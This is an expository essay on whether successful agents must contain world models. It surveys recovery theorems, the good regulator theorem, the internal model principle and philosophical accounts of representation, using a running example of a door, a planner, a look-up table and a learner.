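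The phrase "informationally equivalent" describes the relation between learning a policy for a wide enough range of goals and learning a world model. A planner can compute the policy from the dynamics, and the procedure can approximately recover the dynamics from the policy. The equivalence is inexact at any finite depth, since ten-try bets don't distinguish a 0.65 door from a 0.74 door. Two things can also carry the same information and differ greatly in what someone can do with them. For example, a large number and its prime factors are informationally equivalent, but the factors are hard to compute from the number, and much of cryptography has relied on that difficulty.

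"Need" and "must have learned" are claims about how the agent became competent, but the theorem is only about the finished policy. If someone filled in the rows for the ten-try bets by tossing a coin and got them all right, which would happen about once in two thousand attempts, the procedure would recover the door's dynamics from an agent that had learned nothing. The claims are reasonable when an agent's competence isn't due to luck, because either the agent or its maker had to get the information somewhere.

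Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use the model. They write that the theorem establishes a model in the agent's policy but not its "specific use (e.g. for planning)", and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The argument from equivalent agents goes further, because it also applies to whether the agent stores the model.

### Agents that randomize

Random choices are a problem for the original proof. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each bet always has a one-half chance of winning, and no policy can win with probability above 1, so its failure rate on these bets never exceeds one half. Yet its choices give no evidence about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half and looks for the last bet on which the agent chooses "more than r" at least as often as "at most r". The error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the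 bound on it grows without limit as the failure rate approaches one half.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the premise in another way, requiring only that the agent do well on average over the bets. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than r" for r from 0 to 10, subtracts a half and divides by ten. A perfect agent chooses that side with certainty seven times, which gives 0.65 as before. An agent that hedges, choosing each side exactly as often as that side would win, also gives 0.65, because its probabilities add up to the expected number of successes, which is 7. Neither proof depends on what is inside the agent, so a table with a probability in each row would serve as well as a planner that randomizes.

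### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, from 2024, concerns agents that cope with changes to the environment rather than changes of goal. Levine explains the method with a doctor's choice between two treatments, where a hidden factor decides which one works. The observer sets the factor to 1 with probability α and raises α until a perfect agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments are equally good, which gives an equation in their effects. If one treatment cures 60% of patients regardless and the other cures 30% when the factor is 0, a switch at α = 0.5 implies that the second treatment cures 90% when the factor is 1. Repeating this over many changes recovers a causal model, a graph of which variables influence which, together with their probabilities. The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to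 achieve, that the agent knows which change is in force, and that its decision doesn't alter the variables that determine its score. The method can recover which of two simultaneous variables influences the other, which varying goals alone cannot do because transition probabilities usually leave that open. Like its successor, the theorem leaves open "how, or whether, that model is represented inside the agent", as Levine puts it.

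### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes proves that the observer can still recover the 0.7 if the agent at the door is blindfolded. Only the agent's first action takes skill. After that, it can push and pull at random, and with no deadline it will eventually complete its ten tries, with the same odds as an agent that sees everything.

The result depends on the observer stating the goals in terms of the door's real state, so the agent may win a bet without ever being able to tell that it won. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, then in permanent darkness the door's dynamics would not affect whether the goals were met, and the agent's choices would reveal nothing about those dynamics. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false, since random movement would no longer be good enough.

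Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover the rules by which the agent's observations follow one another. They assume that the observer can reset the environment and so question the agent repeatedly in the same situation. Approximate resets are enough, but they add a small error. The abstract concludes that the agent must "implicitly encode" a predictive model, but the evidence is again that an observer can extract one.

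Even when an agent can't fully observe its environment, its behavior can show something about its memory. Suppose the agent watches a door through an unreliable camera and then has to bet on whether the door is open. The best bet after three reports of "open" differs from the best bet after three reports of "shut". An agent whose memory was in the same state after both histories would bet with the same probabilities each time, so it couldn't make the best bet in both cases. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent that does well on average must distinguish in its memory between histories that call for clearly different predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes a similar approach. It starts by observing that both theorems by Richens and his colleagues give the agent an explicit label for the task or the changed environment. If the agent instead has to work out its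 situation from experience, whatever it knows about that situation must be in its memory.

The argument from equivalent agents doesn't undermine these results, because every agent with the same policy, including the table, has to satisfy them. The table has to keep its place, and after three reports of "shut" it must be at a different row than after three reports of "open". Its current row is therefore a rudimentary record of what it has seen, but that record need not include the chance that a push will work.

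## Models that an observer attributes to a controller

The idea that an agent's success can prove something about its model is older than the recovery theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that controlling something complicated, such as the traffic around an airport, requires modelling it. They applied the same reasoning to brains, arguing that a brain must model its surroundings to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently. According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024), psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists still cite Conant and Ashby's theorem as proof that good control requires an internal model.

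### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby's setting has a system whose state is random, a regulator that responds to that state, and an outcome that depends on both. In the proof, the regulator sees the system's state exactly. A regulator is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out.

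Suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always giving the response whose outcome is more common overall. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely system states. The regulator produces the same outcome in two of them, and in the third it picks at random, with equal probability, between that outcome and a different one. The common outcome has probability 5/6 and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produced the common outcome, the entropy would be zero.

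The best regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It might still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". A regulator without this complexity always responds to the same state in the same way, so its response is a function of the system's state. This is all they mean by calling it a model. They acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models.

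A function can have the same value everywhere, so even the motor that always pushes the door is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator without needless randomness, so it meets the theorem's conditions, but its angle has nothing to do with where the hole is. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely repeats the system's state as its response would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby proved that some best policy needs no randomness.

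Their measure of success is also odd because it rewards predictable outcomes, even bad ones. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with rubbish. If fighting the rubbish would work only some of the time, doing nothing gives the more predictable outcome and so counts as better regulation by this measure.

### A regulator with a limited memory

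Wentworth's repair changes the problem so that the regulator sees some evidence, stores a summary of it, and only then finds out which of many decisions it faces. For example, an agent might watch twenty pushes at an unfamiliar door before it is offered one of many possible bets about the door. If some of the bets are worth taking after fourteen successes but not after thirteen, its memory has to distinguish the two cases. The order of the successes doesn't affect the value of any bet, so an agent that stores as little as possible will forget it. Wentworth proves that, in general, the smallest memory that allows the best decisions corresponds one to one with the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states after seeing the evidence.

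This is a much stronger sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's, and here the model does concern the dynamics, since the count of successes is evidence of how often a push works. But the theorem doesn't determine how the agent stores the count. Suppose an engineer watches the twenty pushes and writes a table of the best answers. Each count leads to a different table, and the order of the successes doesn't change the table. The whole table is therefore a smallest sufficient memory, although nobody could tell from any one row that the count was fourteen.

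### Control without an error signal

Control engineering has a related result from the 1970s, the internal model principle. For example, a car's cruise control receives only an error signal, the difference between the car's speed and the chosen speed. When the car is climbing a long, steady hill at the chosen speed, the error is zero, but the engine still has to supply extra power. The controller must therefore keep producing the right output while its input is zero. It can do this by adding up past errors, because the total stays constant when the error is zero.

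Engineers call this integral control. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) describe it as the reason most industrial controllers exist. Its internal model is the simplest possible, in which the disturbance never changes. If the road rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would have to generate a matching wave. Perfect regulation would require an exact copy of the process behind the disturbance, which Sepulchre and colleagues consider unrealistic in practice.

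Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. One is that the controller needs no input while the system is behaving as desired. This fails if noise keeps disturbing the system, because the controller then has to keep correcting for it. They also point out that the "model" is a correspondence that an outside designer draws up between the states of two systems, not a mechanism inside the controller.

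Such correspondences are easy to find. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Each models the other in the principle's sense, but if someone smashes one with a hammer, the other keeps running as before.

### Two machines in step

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an outside observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses.

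They treat the agent and the environment as two deterministic machines that move in step. The agent's state determines its action. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on its old state and the action, and produces a sensor reading. The agent's next state depends on its old state and that reading.

For example, suppose a door in a windy corridor should stay open. A gust arrives every second minute, and if nothing holds the door, it slams and stays shut. A battery-powered clamp with a gust sensor can grip the door or let go to save power. The clamp has three states.

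| Clamp's state | Action | Next state after a gust | Next state after a calm minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting | Grip | Resting | Braced |
| Braced | Grip | Resting | Does not arise |
| Resting | Let go | Does not arise | Braced |

The observer first chooses a good set, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. Here, those are the combinations in which the door is open. For an animal that regulates its own temperature, the good set could depend on the animal's state instead.

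A good combination can lead to a bad one. If the clamp is resting when a gust is due, the door is open but about to slam. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set as a non-empty collection of good combinations that the two machines never leave once they are in it. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. The clamp has one with four combinations, all with the door open: starting with a gust due, starting with a calm minute due, braced with a gust due, and resting with a calm minute due.

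### Beliefs from a regulating set

The observer now assigns a set of possible environment states to each state of the agent and interprets this set as what the agent believes. Under this interpretation, a braced clamp believes that the door is open and a gust is due, and a resting clamp believes that the door is open and a calm minute is due. A starting clamp believes that the door is open but has no belief about the wind.

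These beliefs have to change consistently. To check this, the observer takes every environment state that the agent considers possible, works out what would follow from the agent's action, and discards any state that would have produced a different sensor reading. The environment states that would follow from the rest must all be among the possibilities assigned to the agent's next state. For instance, if the starting clamp grips and detects a gust, a gust must have been due, so the next minute will be calm, which is the belief assigned to a resting clamp. The agent may forget, so its next belief can include more possibilities than the evidence leaves open, but not fewer.

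Regulating and having beliefs are equivalent because the beliefs are the regulating set, grouped differently. If the observer groups the four combinations by the clamp's state, each group is one of the clamp's beliefs. The machines never leave the regulating set exactly when these beliefs change consistently. Grouping the good set in the same way gives the environment states in which the agent's goal is met. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when the agent always believes that its goal is met. So an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs and always believing that its goal is met.

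The observer has to supply more here than when recovering a model from choices, where the observer learns the door's 0.7 from the agent. To interpret the clamp, the observer must already know that gusts come every second minute, and the interpretation yields only beliefs about the current state of the corridor.

The observer also chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the goal is, and which regulating set to use. If we leave out the combination of a starting clamp and a gust that is due, the other three combinations still form a regulating set. The observer then interprets the starting clamp as certain that the next minute will be calm. This interpretation and the one based on all four combinations are both consistent. Virgo and colleagues think that asking which interpretation is correct makes sense only if the question is about something outside the system, such as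 its designer's intentions.

### The doorstop and the detective

A rubber wedge used in place of the clamp has only one state, which holds the door open through both gusts and calm minutes. Its regulating set pairs that state with both kinds of minute, so an observer can interpret the wedge as believing that the door is open and that the next minute will bring either a gust or calm. This belief is true every minute and never changes.

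Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to explain how their theorem can cover every regulator, including simple robots that seem to work without any model. An observer can attribute to the doorstop a model as complicated as the weather, but the attributed belief can't vary with the doorstop's state, because it has only one. They call this interpretation trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. The clamp's schedule suits only an alternating wind, but the doorstop would work just as well if gusts came every third minute, so it gives no reason to prefer a model in which they come every second minute.

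Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The detective's beliefs change with each discovery, so anyone who knew them would learn something about the case. The clamp is a much simpler example of this, since anyone who sees it braced can tell that a gust is due. Most animals and robots lie between the doorstop and the detective, and Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure where each one lies.

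### Savage and the value of a prize

In economics and statistics, the best-known way to attribute beliefs is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's agent compares acts, each of which has a definite result for every way the world might be. The agent's preferences must meet conditions such as being transitive and ignoring, in a comparison between two acts, any circumstances in which both have the same result. If they meet all the conditions, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected value, calculated from a unique set of probabilities and a scale of values that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

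Suppose an agent must choose between two bets. The first pays £10 if its next push opens the door, and the second pays £10 if a random number from 1 to 100 is no higher than some limit. If the agent switches from the first bet to the second when the limit reaches about 70, an observer can attribute to it a belief that the push has about a 70% chance of working.

The observer doesn't have to know the agent's goals, but must assume that £10 is worth the same to the agent whether or not the door opens. An agent that put the chance of the door opening at 54%, and valued money twice as much when it was open, would switch at the same point. The claim that there is only one set of probabilities depends on this assumption. As with the recovery procedure, the agent could be a table that lists the right bets.

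### Dennett's lectern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who told the story of the chess program and its queen, called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It means treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The alternatives are to predict from physics or from what the thing's parts are designed to do.

In 1981, Dennett discussed a case very like the doorstop, a lectern that could be interpreted as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. It does exactly what an agent with that belief and desire would do. Dennett rejected the interpretation because it gives us no predictions that we didn't already have. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes his condition, attributing beliefs has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact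 does. The doorstop fails this test, but a chess program passes because its opponents can't work out its next move from its circuits.

Dennett argued in 1991 that such beliefs describe real patterns and are not just useful fictions. For example, someone can describe a picture of black and white stripes with some stray specks as stripes with a few exceptions, which takes fewer words than describing every dot. The pattern is there even if nobody notices it. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data and tolerate different errors, without either being wrong. Virgo and colleagues likewise say of their own theorem that the observer chooses the interpretation, but the regularities that make it possible belong to the system.

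### What an attributed model supports

The attributed beliefs are a reliable guide to what the clamp does within the regulating set, but no guide outside it. If the wind misses a gust while the clamp is braced, the clamp gets a reading that its beliefs rule out. No possibilities remain, so the consistency condition holds whatever the clamp does next. One clamp might return to its starting state and pick up the rhythm again, while another might jam. An observer who had watched both in a regular wind could attribute the same beliefs to each.

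The beliefs also belong to whole states of the clamp, so they don't support conclusions about its parts. Either a clockwork mechanism or a chip that simulated the corridor could pass through the three states.

There is a reasonable case for asking nothing more of a model. We attribute beliefs to other people without examining their brains, and these attributions give us some of our best predictions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, this is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Someone who only wants to know what the clamp will do in its usual corridor would gain nothing by opening it up.

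But the equivalence that makes the theorem general also makes it a poor explanation. If an agent regulates exactly when an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to it, those beliefs can't be the reason it regulates. Dennett could answer that they still explain something, because they describe what a clockwork clamp and an electronic one have in common. This description helps predict both clamps, but someone adapting one of them to gusts every third minute also needs to know whether to cut a new cam or change a line of code.

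Thobani therefore requires more than a correspondence. On this view, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the system it models, and the agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. This excludes the golf putter and the wedge. Whether it excludes the clamp depends on what it takes for a state such as "braced" to represent a coming gust.

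## When an internal state counts as a representation of the world

In a regular wind, the clamp is braced exactly when a gust is due. Whether its state represents the gust depends on what a representation is. Cognitive scientists use the word for things inside a system that stand for something else, often outside it. Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation* that they posit such things to explain how people, animals and machines manage a task. Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes one thing stand for another, and these accounts differ on whether anything inside the planner, the table or the learner stands for the door's dynamics.

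### Carrying information

On the most permissive answer, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature, because one varies reliably with the other. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of the mind on this idea. It is appealing because it needs no interpreter, since smoke went with fire before anyone noticed. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and find this concept fairly common in machine learning. There, any non-constant function of a network's input counts as a representation of that input.

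But too many things qualify as representations. According to *Representation Re-construed*, the philosopher William Ramsey objected that a gun's firing pin would represent whether the trigger is down, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. Baker and colleagues add that causes and effects would represent each other. A single cell in the visual system would represent at once an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture.

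Defining representation as carrying information also leaves no room for error. A person who puts on glasses that swap left and right will reach left for a cup on the right, and we would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But its states carry as much information about the cup as before. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Dretske's notion of information rules out error by definition, because a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

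All three door agents pass this test. The door's 0.7 never changes, so nothing inside an agent at this one door can vary with it, and the correlation is instead across possible doors. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that a fixed structure can carry information if it would have been different had the world been different. If the door had opened on 80% of pushes, the planner would have stored 0.8, the engineer would have written some different rows, and the learner's estimates would have settled elsewhere. But if stiffer doors wear down an agent's rubber bumper faster, the bumper also carries information about the dynamics, even though it plays no part in the agent's choices.

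### Having a function, and failing at it

Dretske came to think that the possibility of error was essential to representation. In a passage from 1988 that Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, he wrote that only a system that can misrepresent has, "in its power to get things right, something approximating meaning". He proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets this function when, for example, learning gives it control of some behaviour because it indicated that thing. Like a heart, the state can then fail to perform its function, and so misrepresent. The philosopher Ruth Millikan instead focused on the mechanisms that use the state, and on what had to be true of the world for them to have succeeded in the past.

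The standard test case is a frog that snaps its tongue at passing flies. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) lists three things that the state triggering the snap might represent: a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. In a normal pond, what the frog snaps at fits all three descriptions. But if someone flicks a black pellet past the frog, the state is wrong if it represents food and right if it represents a small dark moving thing. For millions of years, frogs have caught things that fit all three descriptions, so their history doesn't obviously determine which one the state represents.

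A second difficulty is that the theory makes representation depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined a creature, physically identical to a living person, that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. It has no past, so on standard versions of the theory its states have no functions and represent nothing. A planner that lightning assembled beside the door, with 0.7 in its memory, would likewise have no model of the door, although the number would affect its choices just as it affects the ordinary planner's.

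For agents that someone designed or trained, the theory draws finer distinctions than covariation does. The planner's 0.7 has the job of giving the chance that a push works, so it becomes false if the hinge rusts. Each row of the table has the job of giving the best action. Rust turns some rows into bad instructions, but no row had the job of stating how often the door opens. Ward (2026) would deny that such a row represents even what to do. On that account, a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can help bring about its outcome through different sorts of behaviour, and the row for the two-push bet produces only a pull.

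The learner raises the same problem as the frog. When the goal is to have the door open next, its estimate for pushing is near 0.7. That figure matches both the chance that a push opens the door and the chance that a push achieves the goal, which are always equal for this goal. Training adjusted every estimate after a success or a failure, whatever the goal, so it is more natural to say that the estimate's function is to give the chance of success rather than the chance that the door opens.

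### Doing the work of a representation

Ramsey asked whether a state does anything inside the system that only a representation would do. His *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) opens with the solid spheres of ancient astronomy, which astronomers needed to hold the stars in place as the sky turned. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars could stand still without the spheres, but he and others kept them. Ramsey suspected that much of cognitive science had kept "representation" in the same way. He therefore set a "job description challenge", which requires a theory to explain both what gives a state its content and how that state serves as a representation in the mechanism.

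Detectors fail the challenge. As Sprevak explains in a review of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey thinks we can redescribe most of these supposed representations as causal relays or as dispositions without much effect on the science. The firing pin passes on the trigger's movement, and we learn nothing more about the gun by saying that the pin represents the trigger. But according to another review of the book, Ramsey accepts internal models and simulations as representations, because treating their parts as standing for things explains how the system solves its problem.

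By this standard, the lamp that lights when the door is open is a relay. The rows of the table are dispositions to push or pull in given circumstances, and the learner's estimates are dispositions of varying strength, each tied to one goal. The planner meets the standard because an electrical description of its circuits would predict that it pulls when offered the two-push bet, but wouldn't explain why multiplying a stored number by itself leads to good bets. To explain that, we have to say that the number gives the chance of one successful push and the product gives the chance of two.

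Ramsey's standard implies that neuroscientists are wrong to call many things representations, and some philosophers take this as a reason to doubt the standard. *Representation Re-construed* agrees that rusting iron represents nothing, but rejects a different premise of the argument rather than faulting cognitive science. It is also unclear where relays stop and models begin, since a good detector may have more structure than it seems to.

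### Resembling the world

Robert Cummins uses the example of a driverless car to show what a model can do. As the wheels turn, a card with a slot in it moves through the car, and a pin running along the slot steers. If the bends in the slot match the bends in the track, the car gets through even though it cannot sense the walls.

The car succeeds because relations between parts of the card match relations between parts of the track. Shea gives an exact definition. There is a structural correspondence if some function f pairs each internal part v with a thing in the world so that a relation V holds between two parts exactly when a relation H holds between the things paired with them:

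V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On a map, V might be "within 5 cm of" and H "within 5 km of".

Correspondences like this are everywhere. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the towns and rivers of India under some mapping long before the British surveyed the country. The survey added a correspondence that people could use. Defenders of structural representation therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that these mechanisms are paradigm cases of representation because they exploit the correspondence.

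Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, interpret "exploit" causally. A system exploits a resemblance if changing the degree of resemblance would change how well the system does. Their example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region in which "place cells" fire when the rat is at particular locations. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of a maze the rat is in. Distorting that pattern should make the rat worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion.

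An agent's map can cause its behavior whether or not the map resembles the maze, but the resemblance helps explain why that behavior succeeds. Changing the planner's 0.7 to 0.2 has the same effect on its choices at any door. The planner then does worse at the original door, where 0.7 was more accurate, and better at the rusty one, where 0.2 is.

A harder objection is that detectors also resemble what they detect. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its shapes matches the order of temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat doesn't depend on this match. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33° was closer to its shape at 17° than to its shape at 34°, the thermostat would still work, provided that each shape switched the furnace correctly.

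The table is like the thermostat. In a ten-try bet, opening with a push means betting that more than r tries will succeed. The table's rows read "push" for every r up to 6 and "pull" from r = 7 upwards, and this pattern reflects the door's 0.7. But the agent never compares one row with another. The engineer could shuffle the rows, or write each answer in its own code, and the agent would do as well as before if it could still find and decode the right row. Shea uses a similar case against the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who allowed a correspondence to depend on an "interpretive code". That would admit a system that works like a look-up table, with a programmed reaction to each symbol. Shea replies that a system makes use of a relation between the symbols only if the relation exists independently of the reactions.

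The planner uses relations between its rows. It chains them so that each row begins in the state where the previous one ended, just as each action on the real door begins from the state the previous action left it in. The learner instead compares its estimates for pushing and pulling and takes the action with the larger one, so the relation "greater than" between the estimates corresponds to the relation "more likely to succeed" between the actions. It arguably has a structural representation of which action is better, but not of what either action does to the door.

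### Explaining success

Shea's own theory starts from a system's task functions, which are the things it does reliably, in varied conditions, as a result of evolution, learning, survival or design. An internal state represents a condition if its relation to that condition explains how the system performs a task function through an algorithm it carries out. This exploitable relation can be a correlation or a structural correspondence. For a structural correspondence, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal parts, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the task. Shea sets these conditions because representations are supposed to explain behaviour, with correct ones accounting for success and incorrect ones for failure.

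The planner passes both tests, since the 0.7 would have been different at a different door and the planner chains its rows. Planning doesn't always need structure, though. Shea describes someone who likes lemon sweets and hates strawberry ones, choosing between a jar of mostly black sweets and a jar of mostly white ones. They reach into the mostly black jar, happen to get a white sweet, and find that it is lemon. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions would reach into the same jar again, whereas a person who knows what each jar contains switches to the mostly white one. This reasoning needs the probabilities of each action's outcomes, but Shea argues that states which merely correlate with those probabilities are enough.

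Better evidence for structure comes from experiments by Quentin Huys and colleagues, which Shea reports. People learned to move between six boxes by pressing one of two buttons, gaining or losing money at each press. They evaluated sequences of three to five presses in advance, but stopped considering a sequence if it began with a large loss. So they overlooked the best sequence from one box, which lost 70 pence, then lost 20, then gained 140. To plan this way, they must have represented how the boxes connect, although nobody has yet found the brain states that do this.

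According to Shea, we could also say that a system "implicitly represents" a fact p when a step in its computation is useful only if p holds. But then no internal item has p as its content, and the system can't use p in any other calculation. The table's rows are useful only because a push works about 70% of the time, so the table represents this implicitly, though nothing in it stands for the chance. This meaning of "implicit" is more definite than the usual one in discussions of world models.

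Shea takes the frog's state to represent whichever of its correlates explains the frog's success without relying on a further correlation. Small dark things matter to a frog only because they tend to be nutritious, so the state represents a nutritious flying object. By the same reasoning, the learner's estimate represents the chance of achieving the goal, because the chance that the door opens matters only when opening it is the goal.

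The philosopher Frances Egan, who discussed the frog, objects that the world contains no such ranking. Flies, small dark things and nutritious flying things all correlate with the frog's state, and the frog exploits each correlation as much as the others. One explanation is simpler for us because we had already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. If she is right, our verdict on the learner also depends on how we describe its task. Someone who described the task as learning about the door could say the estimate represents the door, at least when the goal is to have the door open next.

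### Content as a gloss

Egan concludes that content is not part of the explanation. She accepts that the internal structures are real and cause behaviour. On her view, saying that one of them represents an edge is convenient shorthand for its reliable correlation with edges in the world. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she adds that the same kind of state might have had a different content or none, and that no special relation ties a state to what it is about.

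Shea had already answered a version of this by arguing that someone who accepts that internal states correlate with distant things, and that these correlations explain success, has accepted everything that matters and disputes only a label. Egan replies that the correlations alone explain the success, so the dispute is about more than a word. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether one can be a realist about the bearers of content and a pragmatist about the content itself. One difficulty is that researchers often decide which patterns in a brain or network to treat as a unit by asking what the patterns are about.

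On Egan's view, it is useful to describe the planner's number as the chance that a push works, because the description summarises how the number behaves across every goal. Describing the table's rows in a similar way would tell us little beyond the fact that a given row makes the agent pull. For the learner, the description is useful for one goal and misleading for others. The three agents still differ, though, because altering the planner's 0.7 changes its choices in the way that a changed door would require. That is a causal claim, which Egan has no reason to deny.

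| What makes a state represent the dynamics | Planner | Table | Learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying information about them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having the function of indicating them, with the possibility of error | Yes | No, its rows are instructions | Doubtful, its estimates seem to be about success |
| Working as a stand-in inside the mechanism (Ramsey) | Yes | No | No |
| Resembling them, where the resemblance explains success | Yes | No | No, but it mirrors which action is better |
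| Having an exploitable relation to them that explains how the task gets done (Shea) | Yes | No, or only implicitly | No, unless we describe its task differently |
| Being usefully described that way (Egan) | Yes | Rarely | For some goals |

The table has a model of the door only under the first criterion, and under that criterion the worn bumper has one too. The theories really differ only about the learner, because its estimates depend on the dynamics and the goal together.

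### Standing for an action not taken

Most of the philosophers' examples concern things that are present, such as flies, edges and temperatures. Dynamics are harder to represent, because they include what would happen if the agent did something it may never do. The planner pulls on the two-push bet partly because of what two pushes would probably have achieved. Those pushes never happen, so no state can be a response to them. Baker and colleagues note that philosophers call abilities that depend on absent things "representation-hungry", because they are hard to explain without internal states that stand for those things.

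A state that stands for an untaken action must therefore affect the choice even when the agent rejects that action, and it must also be about the action's result. Each row of the table names only the winner, so the table contains nothing about the rejected action. The learner compares its estimates for both actions, 0.51 for pulling and 0.49 for pushing. But 0.49 is the chance that pushing would win the bet, and the learner has no record of where a push would leave the door. Shea describes the same gap in animals that learn by habit. An animal that got water by some action while thirsty will keep choosing that action when it is no longer thirsty, because it stored how good the result was but not what it was.

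A record of what has followed an action is also not always a guide to what would happen if the agent took it. In Shea's example, a barometer's falling needle predicts rain, but nobody would expect to cause rain by moving the needle. Suppose a door's hinge sticks in damp weather and an agent has pushed the door only on dry days. Its record of successes is accurate, but the agent can't learn from it what a push would do in the rain.

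Some philosophers think that a real representation must also work when the thing it represents is absent. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski compare a person who turns left at the church and right at the second crossing with one who follows satellite navigation. Landmarks control the first person's choices, while the second person's depend on a map that can also be used to plan tomorrow's trip. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites models of route-planning in which place cells go "offline" and run through sequences to find the shortest way to a goal. Successful planning then depends on how well the internal sequence resembles the journey.

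A model of dynamics must be usable without taking the action, since an agent that had to push the door to find out what pushing does would only be experimenting. But the model may depend on the agent seeing the door. If someone rewired the planner so that it could read its rows only while a sensor was reporting the door's state, it would still work out the odds on both sides of a bet before touching the door. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski likewise allow that a representation can guide behaviour while the thing it represents is present, and they think real systems need detectors to correct their models.

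Working without input isn't enough to make an internal state a representation of the world either. Cummins's car doesn't sense the track, and the slotted card that steers it corresponds to the track. But nothing in the car represents what would happen if it turned left where the slot bends right.

Whether the clamp's braced state represents a coming gust depends on the mechanism. If the clamp changes state only when its sensor detects a gust or a calm minute, it is a detector whose response happens to suit the following minute. If a clockwork drive keeps it alternating after someone unplugs the sensor, its sequence of states mirrors that of the wind, and "braced" stands for a coming gust in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's sense. Once started, both clamps alternate between braced and resting in a regular wind. Neither has a state that stands for what would happen if it let go during a gust,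 so even the clockwork clamp represents the timing of the wind and not the effects of its own actions.

### Applying the criteria to neural networks

A neural network's internal activity is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers have to decide what justifies calling a pattern in it a representation. The usual evidence is that a probe can read some property from the activity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that relying on probes makes sense if representing is just carrying information. In Baker and colleagues' terms, a simple probe also shows that the information is in a format that later parts of the network could use, but not that they do.

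Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, if it meets three criteria. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able in principle to misrepresent the property. The first and third criteria are Dretske's, and the second adds a demand for use. The criteria are relative to a task. In the one-push bet, the learner has an estimate of 0.7 for pushing and 0.3 for pulling. If someone overwrites the 0.7 with 0.2, the learner pulls, which is the right choice at a door that opens on 20% of pushes. Relative to that one bet, the learner seems to meet all three criteria, if we set aside whether the estimate is about the door or about winning.

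*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making the criteria relative to a task, because the resulting claims are less general and so explain less. For the learner, we would need a separate verdict for every bet. The paper also drops the criterion of misrepresentation, which Harding had defended by arguing that misrepresentation explains failure, as representation explains success. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error.

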